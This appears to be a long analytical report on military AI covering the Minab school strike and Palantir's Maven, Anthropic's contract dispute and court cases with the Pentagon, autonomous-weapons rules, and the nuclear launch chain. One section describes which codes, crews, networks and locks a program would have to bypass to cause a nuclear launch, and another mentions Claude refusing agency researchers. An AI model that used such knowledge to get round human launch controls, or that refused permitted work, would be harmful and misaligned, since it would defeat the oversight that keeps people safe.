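The false label predated most of the technology that people later blamed. The school had its own walls by 2017, about seven years before Claude became part of Maven. According to Klare, officials told the New York Times in March that the strike was probably "human error in wartime" and not the result of new technology. A week later, Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts can.

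His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. Six months later, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation agreed that the intelligence was out of date, but told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff had also relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about a target, though it is unclear why.

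This is an unusual form of automation bias, because the staff apparently relied on the absence of a warning. If an officer believes that a program checks the age of its data, a target without a warning seems to have passed that check. "Human error" and "overreliance on AI" can therefore describe the same failure, and Albergotti was too quick to write that the early speculation about AI had proved wrong.

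CNN's account is hard to reconcile with this. Its three sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". That platform may not have been Maven, or different people may have seen different screens. If CNN's sources are right, at least one program displayed the warning Maven's users had hoped for, and the hurry to finish the list is a better explanation than misplaced trust in software.

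The pace of the war could also explain why no one examined the old entry. Three people who know the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the newspaper that current and accurate data had been the biggest challenge since the project's early days. He added that checks matter more as a war speeds up, because the pressure to find targets also grows.

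The missing civilian-harm reviewers might have made the biggest difference. Their work includes mapping the civilian environment and assessing whether non-combatants are present, so they were the most likely to look for a school. But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said it was unclear whether a review would have raised questions about this site. The review didn't happen partly because of staff cuts and partly because CENTCOM decided not to involve the team in planning. CENTCOM could leave the team out because such reviews were routine but not mandatory.

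A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts confirmed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

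Palantir is probably right about the origin of the error. A ranking program that receives a false label and ranks the target highly is working as its buyer requested. But Maven also removed hours of staff work in which someone might have questioned the label, and a company that sells that speed bears some responsibility for the data.

The evidence for outdated data is much stronger than for the other explanations, because anyone can compare the satellite images. The accounts of how people used Maven come from anonymous officials, some of whom may want the software blamed, while Palantir has an interest in blaming the database. The school was on the target list because the data was outdated, but reliance on Maven, the pace and the missing reviewers may explain why it was still there on the morning of the attack.

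### The UN's findings and the Pentagon's unpublished report

The UN mission consists of three independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council. On 17 September 2026 it reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The experts called the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence that anyone had used it for military purposes.

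The legal argument depends on how careless the attackers were. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A serious violation is a war crime if someone commits it deliberately or recklessly. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, the mission believed the United States had been more than negligent, because it had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had been reckless about it. On this reading, an old database entry does not excuse the strike, because checking it was feasible.

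The same Reuters report says, unlike the other accounts, that the mission found the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. That sounds like recent intelligence rather than an entry left unchanged for a decade. Both could be true if planners believed the commander was somewhere in the compound and their old data still counted the school as part of it. In March, one Washington Post source had said the building was on the list as a factory, and another had mentioned an arms depot nearby.

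The mission's report is not legally binding, and the American government rejects it. The White House accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

The Pentagon has not published its report, which could settle some of these disagreements. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. According to Shalev, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. That month President Donald Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

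By September the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has similar language. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru, a Russian site drawing on an article in The Atlantic, wrote that officials had still not explained the causes of the strike.

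### Why several reviews can miss the same error

Maven left the formal steps between a suggested target and a strike in place. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally all take part in the American process, and human reviewers would normally recheck a target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Cooper said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Nothing published about Minab contradicts him, although who approved the school as a target is still unclear.

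Several reviews can be no better than one if they all rely on the same record. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to a Revolutionary Guard naval base has no legal reason to object. A commander who sees the lawyer's approval has even less reason to object, and a launch crew receives only coordinates.

Suppose that 5 of the 1,000 targets on a list are out of date, and that each of three reviewers catches 80% of such errors. If the reviewers use different sources and make their mistakes independently, the expected number of errors that get past all three is

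5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or about one wrong target in every 25 such lists. If all three read the same database and miss the same things, the second and third reviewers add nothing, and the expected number is

5 × 0.2 = 1

wrong target in every list. The organisation chart looks the same in both cases. These figures are invented, but they show why the 2019 note mattered so much. It was a piece of independent evidence, and it was in a system that the targeting staff did not use.

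Adding AI to a legal review doesn't make the review independent either. The Brennan Center writes that the military has reportedly used AI to evaluate whether strikes in Iran would be legal. A program that relies on the same database entry as the lawyer would repeat the lawyer's mistake.

### Whether a public map would have helped

A check against public sources, such as the automated check against Google Maps that some targeting experts hope for, would very probably have found the school. Google Earth showed a play area, and Reuters found the school in a search of Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti.

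The extra work would have been manageable, even at the pace of February. If an automated comparison had flagged 50 of the 1,000 targets, nearly all wrongly, one person spending 20 minutes on each could have examined them in less than 17 hours. Four people could have done it in just over four hours.

Public maps also have errors. They omit many civilian buildings, and an enemy could list a barracks as a school. A map entry should therefore not automatically remove a target from the list, but it is a good reason to look at a recent picture.

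A recent picture would have been stronger evidence, especially next to an old one. The new walls, separate entrances and football pitch were visible from above. The military has software that finds such changes by comparing satellite images pixel by pixel. But Albergotti writes that reviewers commonly send a target for this analysis after they notice something unusual. Without the older image for comparison, they had little reason to notice anything. It is not known whether anyone requested the analysis for Minab. Running it on every old entry before a war would avoid relying on reviewers to notice something first.

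Since the strike, Palantir has given Maven functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. So it was possible to build roughly the kind of check that CENTCOM's staff had expected, and it took Palantir only about half a year. It is not clear whether Maven now holds back a flagged target until someone clears it or only displays a warning. If CNN's sources are right that officials ignored the warnings they already had, a warning alone might not have saved the school.

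## Company terms and military rules on general-purpose AI

Anthropic supplied Claude to the American military on terms that forbade its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop both restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government ordered Claude removed from its systems, though the military kept using it in the war with Iran. Much of the negotiation became public through the lawsuits that followed, so outsiders know more about these terms than about most military AI contracts.

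### A ban the supplier could not enforce

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had its own version, Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection for the commercial version. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes interrupt it, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has less protection. Its monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

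The military's usage policy was also looser than the public one, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two remaining bans were only contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If an officer had put Claude in charge of an armed drone, the company would have found out only if someone told it.

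The bans also did not cover most lethal work. Claude could help staff compile a list of targets as long as people approved the strikes. On the six-step scale, the weapons ban applied only where no person authorised the attack.

### The argument over "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

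Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

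In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and the Pentagon had not accepted. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind AI. The government already buys records about people without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. If that is legal, a ban on unlawful surveillance does little to prevent it.

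The reliability argument is the stronger of the two because a developer knows more than its customers about how its model fails. This argument also leaves customers free to buy from someone else.

According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the two uses Anthropic was worried about. The department objected to a company having the final say. The best version of this argument comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold critical technology or place conditions on it creates a risk even if it means no harm.

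This is a serious point, because people disagree about what counts as an "autonomous" weapon and a battle is a bad time to settle the question with a contractor. But if the Pentagon has no plans for the two forbidden uses, the bans would have barely restricted it. An "any lawful use" clause also rules out only what the law prohibits, and American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company had sought a say in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 the company's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic later said that it had never believed a private company should be involved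 in operational decisions, and that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The California district court found no evidence that it had sought any control beyond the usage policy. Both accounts may describe the same offer, because a supplier would see granting exceptions on request as flexibility, while a commander with minutes to act would see having to call the company as a veto.

The Pentagon sent new wording shortly before the deadline. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it came with legal language that would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will".

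### The blacklist and the two court rulings

On the afternoon of 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying they were "very close". Other agencies were already complying with the president's order. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause work that used Claude.

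Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The two courts also disagreed in their final rulings.

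| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A procurement law from 2010 | A supply chain security law from 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish the company for its public criticism | Because the company refused a contract term |
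| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

Much of the argument was about whether Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, as Michael had warned it might. Lin found that it couldn't, because a deployed model does not change by itself, Anthropic cannot access it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it. By then the government had dropped its claim about a back door.

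The D.C. Circuit's decision to uphold the designation did not depend on Anthropic having a back door into Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use the same version for ever. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that under the 2018 law only what Anthropic does to the model matters.

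The two courts also read the evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two facts that persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. The California order describes the first as a problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency using the commercial version of Claude, and says Anthropic worked promptly to fix it. On operations, the California court found only that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about one, which news reports identify as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in that operation.

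The public health case is weak evidence about what Claude Gov would do in combat, but the majority was right that training is a form of control. Trained refusals are the only company restriction that works inside a classified network that the company cannot see into. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, these refusals can also be a reason to exclude the supplier. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

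On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

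Unless the ruling is overturned, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it for department work. Other federal agencies may still use it under this ruling, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon's own 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed in early September, but the removal was apparently still under way later that month.

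### What the other suppliers accepted

In July 2025 the Pentagon made deals with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. When it broke with Anthropic the following February, OpenAI announced a new agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included the principles Anthropic had fought for: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force.

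The wording that OpenAI published allows all lawful purposes and forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause therefore adds little to the limits the Pentagon already sets itself, and it weakens if Pentagon policy does. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", which is a harsh but largely fair description of the contract language. OpenAI also said it would run the models on cloud servers with its own safety systems, which might let it notice a forbidden use that Anthropic could not have seen.

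Google and xAI have not published their full contracts. Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services, and Amodei wrote that the Pentagon would deal only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". Any agreement either company has signed since then presumably includes that wording.

Google had once gone further than Anthropic. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, it decided not to renew the contract, but Maven continued without it. Google also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It deleted that pledge in February 2025, arguing that companies and governments in democracies should work together on AI that supports national security. Google needed nobody's permission to drop the pledge.

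Suppliers now have even less room to set conditions. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, it requires agencies to write contracts so that no company can prevent the use of an AI system, disable it or materially modify it. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. A supplier that used a technical lock to enforce its terms would therefore violate the memorandum.

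### What Directive 3000.09 requires

With the company terms gone, the Pentagon's own rules matter more. Besides the senior review, Directive 3000.09 sets technical conditions for weapons with autonomous functions. The military must test such a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions from its operator. The Congressional Research Service notes that the military must test the weapon again if its software changes, for example because it has learned from new data.

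The directive does not forbid a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, although a defence official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that it maintains that "a human operator has always been in the loop". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

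Even autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can be hard to tell apart in use. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one, since no person has looked at the tanks it would find. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible for a mistake.

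The directive covers only some military uses of a general-purpose model. A drone with a built-in model that chooses targets would need a review, but a model used in an office to plan an operation would not. The directive also exempts cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles. Just Security says it is unclear how the rules would classify software agents that plan and carry out several steps of a military task, which the industry is already promoting.

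The latest public version dates from January 2023. Trump's memorandum told the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, but no new version appears to have been published by early December. The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command, according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). But the military's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. If the new directive takes the same view, OpenAI's clause could become weaker even if the contract's wording stays the same.

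### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of an autonomous weapon would ask whether it can tell soldiers from civilians in the places where the military expects to use it. A weapon that passes could still hit a school, because the review covers its expected use, not each later attack.

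Article 36 binds more than 170 states, including Russia, China, Britain and France, but no companies. The United States signed the protocol containing it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Pakistan are not parties. American forces still review new weapons under Pentagon rules dating from 1974, which the Pentagon can change. Britain and France accepted the protocol on the understanding that its new rules apply only to conventional weapons, so they would not consider Article 36 to cover a nuclear system.

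It is also debatable whether a language model counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. A model that steers a missile is clearly part of a weapon. One that summarises intelligence reports looks more like office software, although a bad summary can lead to an unlawful attack. Each state decides for itself which models count. States do not have to publish their reviews, no international body checks them, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure.

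Legal reviews can also be quick. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth told the services to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough to review a net gun or a jammer, but would be very short for a learning system whose behaviour depends on where the military uses it. The memo does not cover AI weapons in general.

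### Who can lift these barriers, and who would notice

| Barrier | Who can lift it | How fast | Who would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's public pledge | The company | In a day | Employees, if they know what the customer is doing |
| A ban in a contract | Both parties, or the customer by changing supplier | Hours to announce a new deal, months to replace the software | The military's own staff; Anthropic could not see Claude's use |
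| Trained refusals | The developer, in a new version | As long as training and testing take | The user, as soon as the model complies |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon's leadership; the deputy secretary can waive the senior review | A waiver needs only a decision | Pentagon reviewers, and Congress if the Pentagon reports it |
| Legal review of a weapon | The government that conducts it | Days to years | Rarely anyone outside the government |

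Congress has made it harder to weaken the directive in secret. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, notify Congress of waivers and report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. But Congress still relies mostly on the Pentagon for information. If an officer used an approved weapon in a forbidden way, the misuse would appear in a report only if someone in the military had noticed it and passed it on.

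Few people are in a position to notice a breach. The Brennan Center writes that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of the testing of new weapons. In the congressional auditors' survey of ten military AI projects, four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. KJZZ reports that those principles encourage continuous monitoring but come from a 2021 memo and do not have the force of an instruction. A project can therefore ignore them without breaking a rule.

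An act of Congress would be harder to lift than any restriction in the table, since neither a defence secretary nor a supplier could repeal it. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step, but the rules do not bind the Pentagon until both chambers pass them and they become law.

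## How a nuclear launch order is given, and what blocks a program from giving one

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch, although the Pentagon can approve conventional weapons that pick their own targets. To cause a launch, a program would have to impersonate or bypass the president, then get past the officers, codes and locks that exist to stop people from launching without the president's order.

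Outsiders know the procedure mainly from declassified documents and from people who used to take part in it. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) draws on both, including interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former commander of the American nuclear forces, and Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official who worked on nuclear planning.

### What reaches the president

Planning for a nuclear strike starts long before anyone orders it. The president first issues guidance on what the weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. Military planners then choose targets and assign weapons to them by explosive power, range and accuracy, and lawyers check the options against the law of war. The options go into the "Black Book", which stays near the president at all times. President Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too complicated, so the military simplified it. A former aide compared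 the simplified version to a Denny's breakfast menu. In a crisis, planners could add a small strike after a hurried legal review, but they would not have time to prepare one with hundreds of weapons and new objectives.

Software could help with this planning by recommending targets and matching weapons to them, which are the third and fourth steps on the six-step scale. A civilian program would need secret data and planners who accepted its output, and even then it would only add an option to the book.

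If an enemy launched missiles, American satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations would send the data to the warning teams, to Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars at five sites, from Greenland to California, could confirm the missiles' course about ten minutes after launch. The military wants evidence from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical principles. To pass this test, a false missile attack would have to appear in both infrared and radar data, whereas at Minab several reviewers apparently relied on the same database entry. A president could still decide to launch before the radar data arrived.

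The next barrier is a conference call in which warning officers tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. Increasingly senior officials join the call until someone brings in the president. Congressional Research Service (2024) lists the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff among the participants. Some former insiders say the first notice could be a call to the president's mobile phone, but Kehler and Weaver describe a formal procedure that goes through the White House Military Office. If the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the officer in charge at the command center starts a separate "nuclear decision conference".

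A program has no role in either conference. It could affect them only if an official repeated its output or relied on a screen that displayed it. The program would then influence the conference without controlling it, and none of the later locks would detect that influence.

### The order and its codes

Sole authority means that the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. He does not need the agreement of his military advisers or Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the officers who advise him must then transmit his order. This was not yet the rule in July 1945, when the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the order to drop the atomic bomb and President Harry Truman had little to do with issuing it. Truman took control of further use that August, and the National Security Council put the president's authority in writing in 1948.

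This barrier is institutional. No officer has a legal reason to obey a program, but a president might try to delegate launch authority to one in advance. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated it to military commanders in some circumstances, so there is a precedent for sharing it, though only with people.

To give an order, the president uses the "football", a briefcase weighing about 40 pounds that a military aide carries wherever the president goes. It contains the Black Book and secure communications equipment. The president identifies himself to the command center with a code on a plastic card called the "biscuit". The card, often called "the nuclear codes", only proves who he is. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw his card away with his clothes, and the FBI later recovered it from a bin. Anyone who had found it first would still have needed a secure connection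 and a way to convince the officers that they were talking to the president.

The command center turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, which could go out about a minute after the president spoke. The message is reportedly only about 150 characters long. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, one set of codes to prove that the message is genuine, and another to unlock the weapons. A civilian program could easily write a message of that length, but it would need valid codes and access to the military's transmitters for anyone to act on it.

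### Crews, keys and locks

When the message arrives, the launch crews open a locked safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. A forged message without the right codes would fail this check. The crews also follow the two-person rule, under which no one may perform a critical act alone.

Land-based missiles belong to squadrons of 50. Each squadron has five crews of two officers, and a launch depends on a vote among the crews. By most public accounts, two crews are enough if both officers in each turn their keys. On a submarine, the captain and his deputy open another safe to get a firing key, and the launch reportedly requires four people. The submarine's missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order. If an attack destroyed the underground launch centers, a crew on a special aircraft could launch the land-based missiles by radio, without the underground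 crews.

To do without these people, a program would need control of the launch equipment and some way to turn the keys. The equipment uses dedicated cables and radio links instead of the public internet, so someone would have to connect the program to it, or the program would have to break in. Until 2019, one of the message systems used eight-inch floppy disks, which made it hard to connect to modern equipment. The Pentagon is now replacing many parts of the network, according to the Congressional Research Service. New equipment can be more secure than old, but it also contains more software to check.

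The final locks are the permissive action links (PALs) in the weapons themselves. Public histories describe later models with codes of six or twelve digits that disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. If a six-digit lock allowed five attempts, the chance of guessing the code would be

5 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 200,000.

With a twelve-digit code, the chance would be 1 in 200 billion. The real number of attempts is secret. Not every weapon has such a lock. Aircraft bombs do, including the type the United States reportedly keeps at Büchel, but submarine warheads reportedly rely on the safes and the crew.

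Many warheads also contain sensors that block detonation until they detect the forces of flight or a fall. Even with the correct code, a bomb with these sensors would not detonate in its bunker. Someone would have to load it onto an aircraft and drop it.

These safeguards protect against unauthorized launch orders, but not against an unwise order from the president. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* explains that the system prioritizes carrying out the president's decision quickly and that service members must obey any legal order to launch.

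### What outsiders cannot check

The codes and war plans are secret, and so are the details of the networks, including where they exchange data with ordinary military systems and which programs prepare that data. Many details of the launch procedure, such as the length of the message, come from former insiders and may be out of date.

Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that no civilian program can give an American launch order, because it would have to defeat several kinds of barrier. They can be much less sure whether commercial AI has influenced a briefing that reaches the president. The public record on most other nuclear states is even thinner, so the American chain is a poor guide to how many people or locks would block a program in, say, North Korea.

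### Two meanings of "AI in nuclear command"

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear forces. American doctrine divides it into five functions, which Shanahan lists. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| NC2 function | What it covers | What AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces | Predict when a missile part will fail |
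| Planning | Developing and changing plans for using the weapons | Suggest a weapon for each target |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Summarize intelligence reports |
| Decision-making | Assessing, reviewing and consulting on the use of weapons | Recommend a response to the president |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to use, stop, destroy or disable weapons | Send the launch order |

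Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people used to perform these functions. An AI program that finds a faulty radio link would be part of NC3, but the president's order would pass through the repaired link unchanged. If a program decided whether to send the order, it would have taken over part of nuclear command and control (NC2).

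"AI in nuclear command" can refer to either program, and some software belongs under both headings. A program that sorts satellite signals is part of the NC3 equipment, but it also does some of the situation monitoring that belongs to NC2. General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority. That statement can correctly be read both as a promise to keep AI out of the launch decision and as an announcement that AI was coming to nuclear command.

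The size of NC3 is unclear. Cortino and Murphy give a figure of more than 250 components, the Congressional Research Service cited an estimate of 204 systems in 2025, and Shanahan writes that the Air Force alone owns over 100. He adds that a "staggering number" of other military systems feed into the nuclear ones or could. A ban on AI in NC3 would therefore depend heavily on how it defined NC3.

### What the laws and declarations cover

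Congress addressed the question in Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, gives the section's title as a "Sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion without legal force. The section also states a policy, which the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

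The last phrase applies to carrying out a decision and does not prevent AI from helping to shape it. The provision uses "should" and sets no penalty, so it does not ensure that final authorization remains under human control. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, claims that it does. A later, stricter Senate bill would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*.

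In the best-known international statement, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan calls this consensus encouraging but nonbinding. The agreement covered only the decision, not the warning and planning that precede it. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, which committed them to human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could include intelligence and warning, although the paper did not mention AI. An early draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI contained similar wording, but the published version did not mention nuclear weapons.

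Donald Trump and Xi did not repeat the 2024 commitment in the published outcomes of their Washington summit in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the American fact sheet announced the same two measures but used "super intelligence" in place of AI. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two militaries also planned a memorandum on crisis communication, which could matter more in a nuclear scare than a channel about AI models.

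Two months later, after the leaders met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much wider understanding. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he told CNBC both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observes that China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. The Centrum.cz article also raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each attack. If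 approving the operation is enough, one general could satisfy the agreement by switching on an automatic system.

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also agreed to a joint declaration. In the text published by Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention AI. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

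| Text | States | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN working paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Political commitment |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | United States | Effects of AI on nuclear safeguards | Enacted policy statement, no penalty |
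| Trump–Xi outcomes, September 2026 | United States, China | AI dialogue and incident channel; nothing on nuclear launch | Political commitment |
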